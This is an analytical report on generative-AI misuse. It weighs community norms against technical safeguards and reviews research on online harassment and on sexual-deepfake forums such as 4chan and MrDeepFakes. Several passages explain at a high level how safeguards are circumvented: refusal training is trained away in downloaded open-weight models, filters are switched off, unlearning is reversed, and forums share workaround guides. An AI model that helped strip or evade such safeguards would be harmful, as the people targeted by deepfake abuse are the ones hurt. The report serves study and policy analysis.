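# Community norms and technical safeguards in the misuse of generative AI

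## What does it mean to say that norms matter more than safeguards?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Most people use it for ordinary purposes, but some use it to hurt others, for instance by writing fraudulent emails or turning a classmate's photograph into a fake nude. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines misuse as deliberate use that helps someone carry out "actions that may cause downstream harm". This definition excludes accidents and malfunctions, such as a chatbot inventing a fact.

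Explanations of misuse tend to start from either the user's community or the product. Oehmig (2026), in *High risk, small platforms*, starts from the community. She studied 4chan, an anonymous message board where people request and make sexual deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered sexual images or videos of real people who did not consent to them. She calls this "a socially organised practice, shaped by community norms", and criticises lawmakers for concentrating on the act of creation and paying much less attention to the communities around it. People who start from the product ask what the model can do, who can access it and what it refuses. The claim that norms matter more than safeguards is stronger than Oehmig's, and whether it is true depends a good deal on what it means.

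### Norms as expectations

A community norm is a group's shared idea of what its members do and what they approve of, which members uphold by praise, ridicule or exclusion. People's beliefs about what others in the group actually do (descriptive norms) can differ from their beliefs about what others in the group approve or disapprove of (injunctive norms).

The distinction comes from psychology, where Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) tested it in a study of littering, *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*. Nearly everyone agrees that people shouldn't litter, so the injunctive norm stayed the same while the researchers changed the descriptive one. They either covered the floor of a hospital parking garage with handbills, wrappers and cups or swept it clean. Then they tucked a handbill under each windscreen wiper and watched from hiding what returning visitors did with it. In the littered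 garage, 41% dropped it on the ground, compared with 11% in the clean one. When an accomplice had just dropped a handbill in front of the visitor, which drew attention to the floor, the gap widened to 54% versus 6%.

Seeing someone litter in a clean garage even seemed to make people litter less, though the drop was too small to be statistically significant. That finding has not held up well. A later replication, described in FORRT's *Social Norms*, again found that the state of the surroundings mattered, but that a single piece of litter could be enough to start people littering. The broad result is still useful here because it shows that people can share a rule and still break it when their surroundings suggest that others do. Studies of littering can't establish whether the same is true of sexual abuse.

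The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), gives a stricter account. For her, a social norm is neither a pattern of behaviour nor a private conviction. It exists when enough people know of a rule for a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it on condition that they hold certain beliefs about others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets these beliefs out:

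- Empirical expectations: a person believes that enough of the group follows the rule.
- Normative expectations: a person believes that enough of the group expects them to follow it, and may punish them if they don't.

What counts as "enough" differs from person to person. In Bicchieri's account, norms differ from morals because the preference for following a norm disappears without the expectations. She imagines a society where bribery is widespread and tolerated, even though it is illegal and many people privately condemn it. We could not tell whether someone there would bribe an official just from knowing that they condemn corruption.

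She explains the mechanism with game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating no matter what the other does, so both cheat, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A norm of cooperation changes the players' preferences. Each now ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual cheating second, cheating a cooperator third and cooperating with a cheater last. This new game has two stable outcomes, everyone cooperating and everyone cheating, and which one the group reaches depends on what its members expect of each other.

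The same logic can hold a harmful practice in place. A member who privately doubts it but assumes that nobody else does has little reason to act on those doubts. Such mistakes are common. In a survey cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord was willing to let to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Philosophers disagree about whether such a group has a norm. Brennan and colleagues say a norm exists only if a significant share of members really hold the attitude and a significant share know this. Bicchieri's account requires only the expectations. The dispute matters in practice because correcting a false belief about one's peers is probably easier than changing what they sincerely want.

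### Safeguards, and what happens to them after a download

In this report, a technical safeguard is any feature of a model or product that makes harmful output harder to get. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses the term a little more narrowly, only for methods from machine-learning research. Our definition also includes identity checks, but it excludes watermarks because they help people trace an image after someone has made it.

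The last column of the table covers open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter outside the developer's control. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output. The entries draw on Casper and colleagues and on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks.

| Safeguard | What it does | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Keeps harmful material out of what the model learns from | Remains, though users can retrain the model on what it missed |
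| Refusal training | Teaches the model to turn down harmful requests | Users can train it away |
| Unlearning | Suppresses a capability the model has already learned | Users can often restore it |
| Input and output filters | Block harmful requests or results with separate software | Users can switch them off |
| Usage monitoring | Lets the developer spot abuse and close accounts | The developer cannot see use on private machines |
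| Access limits | Restrict who may use the model, and which functions | No longer apply to the copy |

These measures sometimes fail even on a company's own servers. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time. Developers therefore combine several measures so that one may catch what another misses. Someone who downloads the model can avoid most of them, starting with filters, which are separate from the model. Refusals and unlearning are built into the weights, but anyone who can retrain the model can try to undo them. The report cites research that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples.

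A developer canntake back the release of an open-weight model. When OpenAI found that an April 2025 update had made its hosted GPT-4o model excessively flattering, it returned to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, which people download more than three million times a month. If OpenAI stopped offering it, existing copies would still work. Websites that host such models can remove them, but this hinders casual users more than determined ones.

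Filtering the training data is the hardest safeguard to undo, because it leaves less for the user to unlock. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful examples before training can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added later. Casper and colleagues find filtering more promising for whole fields of technical knowledge than for simple tendencies such as toxic language. For example, a developer can filter out much of virology, but can hardly prevent a model from learning to insult people.

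### Three things the claim could mean

One meaning is that norms explain better than safeguards why some people misuse a tool and others don't. This is plausible, but it could be true even if safeguards prevent a great deal of harm. Everyone who uses the same version of an app faces much the same safeguards, so the safeguards can explain little of the difference between those users. Comparing people across tools with very different safeguards could give the opposite result. A finding that peer groups predict misuse within a single app would therefore be very weak evidence about whether the app's filters work.

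It can also mean that changing norms would prevent more harm than improving safeguards. This is the version that matters for deciding how to spend money, and it doesn't follow from the explanatory one, because a powerful cause can still be hard to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Ryan Muldoon's argument that, unlike with a law, there is no simple way to change a social norm on purpose. But norms sometimes change abruptly, and the entry gives the example of smoking in public without asking permission.

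The claim can also mean that safeguards fail unless norms support them. In its strict form this is false, because a model that never learned to produce convincing nudes is a poor tool for making them whether or not its users approve of the restriction. It is much more credible that safeguards last longer where people don't admire those who break them. If a community treats evasion as a shared project, members share what they discover, and a filter that would have stopped each of them alone soon stops few of them. Norms inside companies matter too, since somebody has to decide that a safeguard is worth its drawbacks. But this weaker claim doesn't establish that norms matter more than safeguards.

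### The case that companies set the level of misuse

The opposing view is that a few companies largely determine, early on, how much misuse there will be. A model is bad at producing what its training data lacked, and the developer chooses the data. The developer also decides how strictly to filter the hosted product and whether to release the weights. Developers can make all these decisions without users' approval, and nobody can undo a release of the weights.

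Most would-be abusers, on this view, are also neither skilled nor persistent. Marchal and colleagues reviewed 191 cases reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024, and most involved readily available functions that took minimal technical expertise. Press reports miss covert misuse, so skilled abusers are probably under-represented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise expects that many users of open-weight models will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. A modest obstacle may be enough to stop such people, even if an expert could get round it.

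Those who emphasize safeguards can also respond that contempt for women is far older than image generators, so contempt alone cannot explain why a new form of abuse spread when it did. The communities that now teach this abuse needed a capable tool in order to form. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that company choices predictably shape misuse and that early releases help to set the norms later users inherit. If they are right, some of the harm attributed to norms began with a missing safeguard. It is also easier to put pressure on a dozen developers than on millions of users.

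The view that safeguards matter more than norms can be tested in its strongest form, which predicts that misuse should fall when a company tightens its product's safeguards, even if nobody's attitudes change.

However, safeguards inside the model have a limit that engineering can't remove. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on facts the model never receives. Their clearest example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email, perhaps about an urgent deadline, with a link to a malicious page that the model writing the email doesn't see. To rule out phishing, a developer would have to stop the model from writing emails. Disinformation works similarly, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

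They conclude that most defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. This is not an argument for norms, because the authors barely discuss communities and also want the companies that host models to monitor for abuse, which is a safeguard in the sense used here.

Sexual deepfakes fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument awkwardly. They first listed these images as an exception, then withdrew the exception after a reader objected that a model cannot know whether the person in a picture consented. It can refuse non-consensual nudes only by refusing all nudes. But Narayanan and Kapoor add that many developers reasonably accept that trade-off, whereas hardly anyone would accept a model that refuses to write emails. They do exempt sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.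 Cullen O'Keefe's *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) replies that the best place to intervene varies from case to case and that blanket rules don't help. That seems right, and the model looks like one of the better places to intervene against sexual deepfakes.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows what the disagreement over intervention turns on. Every number in it is invented.

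An image tool has a million users. Of these, 4% try to make abusive images of real people. Each makes ten attempts, and half the attempts succeed:

1,000,000 × 0.04 × 10 × 0.5 = 200,000 abusive images.

Now suppose that a change in norms halves the share of people who try. The total falls to 100,000. If a better safeguard instead cuts the success rate from 50% to 5%, the total falls to 20,000, so the safeguard has a much larger effect.

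That result assumes that people who meet the safeguard stay where they are. Some may go to another tool, which researchers call displacement. If 20% of those who try move to an unguarded tool where 90% of attempts succeed, the 32,000 who stay make 16,000 images and the 8,000 who leave make 72,000. The total is 88,000, and the safeguard is only just ahead. In general, if a share *d* moves, the total is

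400,000 × [0.05 × (1 − *d*) + 0.9 × *d*].

This reaches 100,000 when *d* is about 23.5%. Above that, halving the share of people who try works better than the safeguard. Above about 53%, the safeguard increases the number of abusive images.

| Invented scenario | Abusive images |
|---|---|
| No change | 200,000 |
| Half as many people try | 100,000 |
| Success rate falls to 5%, nobody moves | 20,000 |
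| Success rate falls to 5%, 20% move | 88,000 |
| Success rate falls to 5%, 30% move | 122,000 |
| Half as many try, success rate falls to 5%, 20% move | 44,000 |

The comparison also depends on what is counted. Because a single image can be enough to hurt someone, one might count the people who get at least one. If 40,000 people each make ten independent attempts with a 50% chance of success, practically all of them get an image. A safeguard that lowers the chance to 5% reduces that number to about 16,000, or 40%, while norms that halve the number of people who try reduce it to about 20,000. The safeguard's total is then only a fifth lower than the total under norms, whereas counting every image made the total under norms five times as high. On the count of people, the safeguard's advantage disappears once about 16% of users move to a tool without it.

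The example favors norms by assuming that people who stop trying have given up for good, when some might move to a group that still applauds them. It also compares a halving with a nine-tenths cut, and nobody knows which is easier to achieve. In practice, the quantities are not independent. A forum that shares workarounds raises the success rate, and one that recommends other tools raises displacement, while a refusal may discourage some people from trying again.

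### What evidence could decide

A researcher would want to compare how different communities use the same tool and how one community uses different tools. If two communities use the same image generator and far more people in one try to abuse it, the generator's safeguards can't explain the difference. Norms can't explain it if a single community has two versions of a model that differ only in their safeguards, and people abuse the weaker version more.

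Real cases only approximate this comparison. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) contrasts MrDeepFakes, a site that allowed only celebrity targets and charged for custom work, with 4chan, which had no limit on targets and no fees. The two communities used similar technology under different rules. But the study attributes the shift towards targeting ordinary people both to falling technical barriers and to the way users request images and others supply them, so it doesn't isolate the effect of culture. Kamachee and colleagues make the reverse comparison, with one website's users and three generations of an image model, though they allow that community preferences may explain part of the difference.

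People also choose their communities. Someone who already wants to make sexual deepfakes will look for a forum that welcomes them, and the forum will then look like the cause. Researchers cannot tell from posts alone whether the forum changed its members' behavior. Bicchieri holds that a norm consists of expectations, so researchers have to ask people what they think others do and approve of, preferably before they join, and then see whether changing those beliefs changes their own behavior.

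Displacement is even harder to observe. A company can count the requests its product refuses and the accounts it closes, but it generally cannot tell whether a user who left gave up or downloaded an open-weight model. Once the model is running on a private machine, nobody else can easily find out either.

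## Why do people join in group harassment online?

Most research on online group harassment predates today's image generators and deals with insults and threats. It is still useful for understanding AI misuse because it addresses why people take part in harassing a stranger when they have nothing material to gain. Alice Marwick (2021) argues in *Morally Motivated Networked Harassment as Normative Reinforcement* that such people are often enforcing their group's norms and believe they are in the right.

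Marwick, a communication researcher, distinguishes several kinds of harassment. In dyadic harassment, one person targets another, as a stalker does. Normalised harassment is routine name-calling in places such as online games. In networked harassment, a group of people connected through social media attack one person, and each may contribute very little. Platform rules fit the dyadic kind best. One of Marwick's interviewees pointed out that Twitter might recognise harassment when one person sends fifty messages, but not when a popular account posts one criticism and fifty followers each send one message.

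### From accusation to silence

Marwick's model covers only networked harassment. In one of her cases, a writer she calls Nicole, who campaigns against contempt for fat people, had asked readers to fund her work through Patreon, a site where audiences pay creators. A "fat hate" blog wrote about this, and the complaint that caught on was that she was making money dishonestly by promoting bad health. Marwick thinks networked harassment requires an accusation like this, which appeals to values the group shares, and that dislike of the target isn't enough.

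A popular account or community then has to spread the accusation. Another interviewee, Adrienne, posted about gender in novels for young adults, and hardly anyone noticed until someone with about 50,000 followers called her comments racist. Such followers are outraged because they hold the moral views that make the accusation sound serious. By writing to the target, they show each other that they uphold the norm and belong to the group. Nicole received hundreds of messages a day. Members of a Reddit forum tried to calculate how many hours she worked and how much her conference spent on coffee, and one who had run into her at a local supermarket encouraged others to look for her. Attackers also tend to seize on a target's gender, race or religion, even when the original complaint was unrelated.

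In the last step, the target goes quiet, so the group enforces its norm whether or not the target accepts it. Nicole has mostly stopped writing in public. Strangers called Elise, a musician, an anti-white racist after she criticised a white-owned Chinese restaurant, and she now says little about racism or politics.

Marwick interviewed 28 people who had experienced harassment and nine trust-and-safety workers, the platform employees who handle abuse. She presented her model to later interviewees and refined it in response to their comments. She tried hard to recruit harassers, but none came forward, which leaves a serious gap in a theory about motives. People who receive abuse can describe it, but they are badly placed to know why strangers sent it. The interviews with platform workers help somewhat, since these workers often deal with perpetrators.

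Marwick notes that harassers often seem to construct their justifications after they attack someone. People who attacked Anita Sarkeesian, a feminist critic of video games, first accused her of advocating censorship and later moved on to other charges. An accusation that people replace easily looks more like an excuse for the harassment than its cause. But an excuse can still help a crowd grow if it lets hesitant people join without feeling like bullies.

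### When harassment seems deserved

In *When Online Harassment Is Perceived as Justified*, Blackwell, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested whether an accusation makes harassment easier to excuse. They showed 160 people a made-up tweet in which "Amy" insults "Sarah" and tells her to kill herself. Some participants saw only the tweet, while others first read that Sarah had stolen either $100 or $10,000 from an elderly couple. Everyone then rated the tweet on seven-point scales.

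People rated the tweet as more deserved after a theft, by 1.6 points for $100 and 1.9 points for $10,000, and as more justified, by 1.1 and 1.2 points. The differences between the two sums were not statistically significant. The theft did not significantly change how appropriate people thought the tweet was, and most ratings in the study stayed near the bottom of the scale. So people can keep the rule against harassment but make an exception for a particular target, which a survey that only asked whether harassment is appropriate would miss.

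In a second experiment, all 432 participants read that Sarah had stolen $1,000. Some saw Amy's tweet alone, some saw it with five replies supporting her, and some saw those five plus one reply objecting to Amy's behaviour. The supportive replies made no significant difference. People who saw the objection rated the harassment as less deserved (by 0.7 points) and less justified (by 0.5 points) than people who saw the tweet alone. These are fairly small effects on opinions about fictional people, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone would join in.

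The supportive replies had no apparent effect, which counts against the idea that crowds persuade onlookers. However, *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*, an earlier psychological study, found that people feel more punitive when they think others share their condemnation. Both results could be right if thinking that others agree makes people angrier without changing their judgment of what the target deserves.

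### Bad moods and bad examples

Harassers can be ordinary people. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) paid 667 Americans to take a quiz and then comment on an article urging women to vote for Hillary Clinton. Some got an easy quiz, while others got one so hard that they averaged about two correct answers out of 15, which put them in a bad mood. The first three comments below the article were either civil or abusive. Two raters who didn't know which version a participant had seen judged the new comments, counting insults, provocation and irrelevant remarks as trolling.

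| | Civil first comments | Abusive first comments |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% trolling | 47% trolling |
| Hard quiz | 49% trolling | 68% trolling |

Even the lowest figure is high, partly because the definition is broad and partly because participants had to post something to complete the task, whereas an annoyed reader can ordinarily close the page.

So the researchers also analysed 16.5 million comments on the news site CNN.com, where users had flagged 3.5% as abusive. If users had flagged none of the first four comments in a thread (a comment and its replies), a newcomer who wrote the fifth had a 2% chance of being flagged. With one flagged comment the chance was 7%, and with four it was 49%. About a quarter of all flagged comments came from people with no earlier flags.

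Some of this clustering has causes other than imitation. Certain subjects make people angry, and a reader who reports one comment may well report others near it. When Cheng and colleagues compared threads under the same article, the gap was smaller but did not disappear. In threads where the opening comment was flagged, 9.6% of later comments were also flagged, compared with 5.9% in other threads.

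The researchers also tried to predict which comments users would flag. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based on the preceding comments scored 0.74, while those based on a user's overall record scored 0.66. This supports the view that the situation matters more than the person, but they had removed banned users, many of them persistent trolls, from the data. Including those users would probably have made personal history look more important.

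### What likes teach

People can quickly learn what a group does by copying the comments above their own. They also learn, more slowly, from likes and shares. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) studied this slower learning in 7,331 Twitter users. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh, a Supreme Court nominee whom a woman had accused of sexual assault, and half about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. The researchers trained software to recognise moral outrage and ran it on the users' 12.7 million tweets.

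Twitter users expressed more outrage the day after their outraged tweets got more likes and shares than usual, even after adjusting for how much they tweeted and how popular their other tweets were. The effect was small. If someone who usually got five likes and shares got ten for an outraged tweet, the model predicted 2–3% more outrage the next day. Brady and colleagues argue that this can add up across a platform. It may, but they also found that feedback mattered less to users with a longer history on Twitter, so the effect probably doesn't keep compounding for each person.

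Users whose networks were more politically extreme also expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics. This may be because outraged people follow extreme accounts, so the researchers ran two experiments with 120 participants each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network, nine of which expressed outrage for one group and none for the other. They then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to collect as many likes as they could.

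In the first experiment, people who had seen the outraged feed favoured outrage by about five to one on their first choice, before any feedback. People who had seen the neutral feed favoured neutral tweets by about 1.7 to one. Reading twelve tweets was therefore enough to teach people a norm. Outrage then earned more likes in both groups, and both moved towards it. The group that began with the outraged feed learned less from the likes, presumably because it already knew the network's preferences. The instructions told people to learn those preferences and seek likes, so the experiment can't show how much people care about either in ordinary life.

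People who join in may also misjudge how angry the group is. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked people on Twitter how outraged they had felt when they wrote a message, then asked others to judge. The observers consistently guessed too high. A newcomer could easily make the same mistake about a group and act on it.

Evidence on hate speech is less consistent. *The Effects of Social Approval Signals on the Production of Online Hate* (Walther, 2024) proposes that people post hate mainly to win approval from like-minded users. *Social Approval and Network Homophily as Motivators of Online Toxicity* (Jiang, Luceri and colleagues, 2024) supports this, finding that approval, especially retweets, preceded more toxic posts. The study covered about 3,000 anti-immigrant Twitter users, according to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where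 the lead author trained.

Yang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness*, found nearly the reverse on Gab, a network that tolerates a great deal of hate. People's next posts became less toxic after likes and more hateful after dislikes, and the increase after dislikes lasted for three months. Walther co-authored both studies, so the conflicting results don't come from rival research groups. Posts also became milder when nobody responded, so part of the drop after likes may just be people returning to their usual level after an especially hateful post.

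The Gab result also complicates the hopeful finding about dissent. In Blackwell and colleagues' experiment, an objection softened onlookers' views, but Yang and colleagues followed the person who had posted the hate. Public disapproval could therefore restrain onlookers while hardening the offender.

### Attacks that nobody orders

Onlookers become participants in harassment when they request, praise, repeat or escalate what they see. This makes responsibility hard to assign, because a popular figure can start an attack without asking for one. Lewis, Marwick and Partin (2021) studied this in 15 YouTube response videos, in which a creator argues against someone else's video. The creators present these videos as debate and themselves as defenders of reason. They also portray the target as irrational and immoral, and address viewers as people who share the values they accuse the target of violating.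 Lewis and colleagues call these videos a "blueprint for harassment" because they give viewers reasons to think that the target is wrong and that attacking them would be fair. Viewers then use YouTube's social features to harass the target.

Each contribution to group harassment can look innocent, as it did in the case of Carlos Maza, a gay Latino video producer whom the conservative YouTuber Steven Crowder had repeatedly insulted in videos. *Reading Mean Comments to Subvert Gendered Hate on YouTube* (Sparby, 2021) recounts Maza's complaint that Crowder's fans published his personal details and that he received hundreds of texts reading "debate steven crowder". One such text is an invitation, and a moderator who looked at the texts one by one would find little to object to in the wording.

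Fifteen videos can show how this works but not how often a response video leads to harassment, which matters for what platforms should do. In *There's No Justice Like Angry Mob Justice*, the legal scholar James Grimmelmann suggests that the law might treat certain moral callouts as incitement, even when they don't mention threats. But legitimate criticism often takes the same form. When large accounts shared Elise's tweet about the restaurant, she worried that their followers would attack its owner, and a rule aimed at Crowder could have applied to her too.

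### When the motive is amusement

Much AI-made abuse doesn't start, as Marwick's sequence does, with someone accused of breaking a rule. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, and 3.2% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the most common reasons for making them were to experiment with the technology and to show off. Sharers most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. Only 22% of makers and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation.

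Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, interviewed 10 perpetrators and 15 victims in Australia and found that perpetrators justified and minimised what they had done. Many blamed the victim or called it a joke, according to Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse*. Such self-reports probably understate malice, since a joke is easier to admit to. Still, it would be a stretch to say that someone who wants to try out an app is punishing a breach of norms.

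It therefore makes sense to distinguish outrage-driven participation, where people join to punish someone, from entertainment-driven participation, where they join for amusement, sexual interest or status. The table compares typical cases, but real cases often mix the two.

| | Outrage-driven | Entertainment-driven |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | An accusation | A photograph, a request or a new tool |
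| What participants get | A sense of being right, and of belonging | Fun, arousal or admiration |
| Usual excuse | The target deserves it | It was only a joke |
| What the target could do to avoid it | Follow the group's rule | Very little |

People who join organised raids on YouTube videos seem to enjoy them as a group activity, though the victim sees outrage. *Online likes for toxic social media posts prompt more and more hateful*, an article in The Conversation on Walther's theory, describes attackers who pick a video that touches on race or gender and fill its comments with abuse. They then return to the forum where they planned the raid to post screenshots and congratulate each other. Members of deepfake forums who make images for others are similarly rewarded with thanks and praise, without needing outrage as a pretext.

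The parts of the theory about audiences carry over best. People can learn from examples what a group does, whether the group is angry or amused, and Cheng and colleagues found that bad behaviour spread even among people with no record of it. A public image tool could make imitation particularly easy. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) note in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that requesting, generating and publishing an image with the chatbot Grok on X have become a single public act.

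It is less certain that findings about learning from likes apply to people who make fake nudes to impress their friends. Brady and colleagues repeated their analysis for negative emotion in general, and feedback had a weaker effect in the Kavanaugh group and none in the United group. Moral outrage may be unusually responsive to approval. If so, results about outrage are weak evidence about fake nudes, but studies of text alone cannot settle this.

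Marwick's requirement that many people take part does not fit AI abuse well. One person with an image generator can produce as much material as a crowd. In Umbach and colleagues' survey, the most common targets were current or former partners. Much of this abuse involves one person targeting another, even if a group taught the abuser how to do it or laughed at the result.

A target's silence can also mean different things. Elise could reduce her risk by no longer writing about racism, which was what her attackers wanted. A woman whose classmate runs her photograph through a nudify app, which makes fake nudes from ordinary pictures, has broken no rule that she could start obeying. She and her friends may still stop posting pictures of themselves. That would push women out of public view much as Marwick describes, even though nobody set out to enforce a rule.

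Recent research on AI-made abuse tends to start from gender and power instead of Marwick's sequence. For example, *Deepfake Abuse and Gendered Digital Creative Violence* (Arora, Miranda Mora and Zarzycka, 2026) draws on interviews with 12 survivors, activists and experts in Mexico to examine how generative AI changes the harm itself. Interviews like these can't show whether an audience causes people to make more images or merely gives them somewhere to post them.

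Motive should also affect how well safeguards work. An angry crowd that can't get an image out of a chatbot can go back to insults and threats, which need no AI. A modest obstacle is more likely to stop people who were only curious about the tool, and the survey suggests there are many of them. People who want a picture of a specific woman, or the admiration of a forum, are likely to try harder.

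## How do sexual-deepfake communities teach, reward and justify abuse?

Some online forums give people the means to make sexual deepfakes and an audience that admires them. Researchers have focused on 4chan and on MrDeepFakes, which hosted sexual deepfakes of celebrities from 2018 until it closed in 2025. On both sites, some users (requesters) asked for images or videos of someone, and others (providers) made them.

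Many of the posts are public, so researchers can fairly easily see what members tell each other, but it is harder to find out why they take part. In *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023) report that they advertised paid interviews on MrDeepFakes and got more than 250 views but only one interview.

### How newcomers learn

MrDeepFakes was partly a technical help forum. In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) found that 81% of question threads got a reply, half of them within about three and a half hours. Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, has a similar reply rate but faster answers. Members with accounts less than 45 days old started 39% of the question threads. Other members were friendly to them, and some offered private tutoring.

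People could end up on MrDeepFakes, a pornography site, without looking for pornography. Timmerman and colleagues sampled 30 YouTube tutorials on deepfakes, and more than half linked to software whose page sent users to MrDeepFakes for help. Some members hoped to work in film effects. When one pointed out that not everybody was making porn, another answered, "You are on a porn site dude." The reply was fair, since 98.5% of the threads asking for a deepfake were in the pornographic sections. Someone who came to learn the skill therefore also learned a descriptive norm, that people used it to make pornography.

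In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the same process on 4chan. They collected 282,154 comments, posted between June and November 2025, from a single discussion that members restart whenever it reaches the site's length limit. They labelled 400 comments by function, then trained software to label the rest. Only 1.3% came from "educators", who share guides or answer requests for help. But two-thirds of the posts that shared a resource got at least one response, compared with 57% of those that shared images or other content.

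More than 95% of the comments were anonymous, so the researchers could follow only the 391 people who used a name. Of these, 172 posted AI-generated content. For 101 of them, this was their first recorded activity, while the other 71 nearly always started by chatting. Of those 71, 40 (56.3%) had interacted with an educator before they posted any content of their own. One user asked for a guide, got it, said thanks and later posted a first image.

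Medeiros and colleagues suggest that going after the people who teach may deter abuse better than going after images alone. They may be right, but the 56.3% is weak evidence for it because the study doesn't give the same rate for the other 219 named users, who never posted AI-generated content. If about 123 of them had also dealt with an educator, the rates would be equal, and contact with an educator wouldn't predict whether someone posts it.

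Even a large difference between the groups wouldn't prove that educators turn people into creators. Some people may have decided to make an image before they asked for help. People who spend a lot of time in the discussion also have more chances both to meet an educator and to post something. And the 391 who picked a name on a site where hardly anybody has one may be unusually keen on recognition, so they may not resemble the anonymous majority.

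The researchers add that 56.3% may be too low, because people who were already making images before June 2025 don't count as newcomers. Leaving them out does make 71 an undercount, but it could make the percentage either too low or too high, depending on how those earlier creators learned.

A better test would compare people who asked for help and got it with people who asked and were ignored. The comparison would be imperfect, since the ignored ones may have asked lazier questions, but both groups would at least have wanted to learn. It seems very likely that teaching helps some people do what they otherwise couldn't, but nobody knows how many would have managed anyway. Members post links to the same written guides each time they restart the discussion, and 31 of the 71 new creators had no recorded contact with an educator.

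### Praise, status and money

Oehmig studied how 4chan users treat the people who make sexual deepfakes for them. She used keywords to collect 7,616 posts from December 2025 to early March 2026 and found 777 uses of "wizard" or "wiz", the forum's name for these providers. Requesters also called providers "Boss" or "Master" and told them they were kind, noble or powerful. Some openly offered "praise and adoration" in return for images. Users addressed each other as brothers or friends but widely used gendered slurs for the targets.

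The count of 777 is weaker evidence of admiration than it looks. "Wizard" is flattering, but it is also the ordinary word for the role, so many of those uses may express little admiration. Oehmig also chose posts by keyword, so her counts don't measure how common such talk is on 4chan as a whole. And since most requests there go unanswered, requesters have a selfish reason to flatter.

The labels in Medeiros and colleagues' data are better evidence of approval because they cover a whole discussion. In that discussion, 21,662 comments praised something and 3,754 criticised something, a ratio of nearly six to one. The totals don't separate moral objections from complaints about quality. People who find it all repellent presumably don't stay to comment, so the ratio reflects the reception a member can expect but is weak evidence of what visitors think.

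About 90% of members' reactions to shared add-ons (small files that adapt an image model to one person's likeness) were positive, but 30% of their reactions to links for commercial nudify apps were negative. People on MrDeepFakes also valued skilled work. Moderators warned buyers against "cheapfakes", and some buyers wrote of artists and masterpieces. In 7% of the paid requests that Han and colleagues read closely, the buyer presented the video as a service to the community, typically because nobody had yet made one of that woman. The researchers consider this a new motive for online abuse. It could also be a sales pitch, since a buyer who can't pay much has good reason to tell a provider that the work is art and that thousands will watch it.

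MrDeepFakes formalised reputation by giving some creators "verified" status. To qualify, a user needed an account at least 30 days old, three videos on the site and proof of knowing how to make them. The 488 verified creators got a coloured label beside their names, skipped the checks on new uploads and could sell their work. Only 58 posts included prices, which ranged from $1 to $1,500. Sellers' advertised prices averaged $87.50.

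*From Celebrities to Anyone* reports that some providers of sexual deepfakes on 4chan seem to use free images as a portfolio, with contact details for paid commissions in their posts or even their usernames. This makes it hard to say how much of the work people do for admiration and how much for money. The difference matters for prevention, because a less admiring audience might discourage providers who mainly want applause, while cutting off payments would probably do more to discourage those who mainly want customers.

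### A few prolific providers

In the first weeks of 2026, 4chan's board for adult requests carried 24,105 images and videos that *From Celebrities to Anyone* classed as sexual deepfakes. The paper identified 61 "active providers", people who used a name and posted at least five items. They posted 4,981 items, or 20.66% of the total. The most prolific posted 780, and the top ten posted nearly two-thirds of the group's items. Seventeen of the 61 also gave technical advice.

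The paper's evidence supports a weaker claim than its conclusion that a small group keeps the whole system running. Nearly four-fifths of the items came from posters outside that group, and since 91% of posts on the board were anonymous, nobody can tell whether those posters were fifty people or several thousand. The evidence from MrDeepFakes is stronger because its users had lasting accounts. There, 657 people uploaded more than 95% of about 43,000 videos, and one seller replied to 531 requests. Han and colleagues point out that such concentration is normal on social media.

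Prolific providers may also create demand, perhaps because people ask when somebody is likely to answer. Requests on the 4chan board peaked when the leading provider opened new threads, and active providers had started the five threads with the most requests. But the researchers didn't check what else was happening on those days, and a provider might open threads when the board is already busy. Some of the requests would probably have come anyway, a day later or in another thread, so showing that providers increase the total would require checking that requests don't fall below their usual level afterwards.

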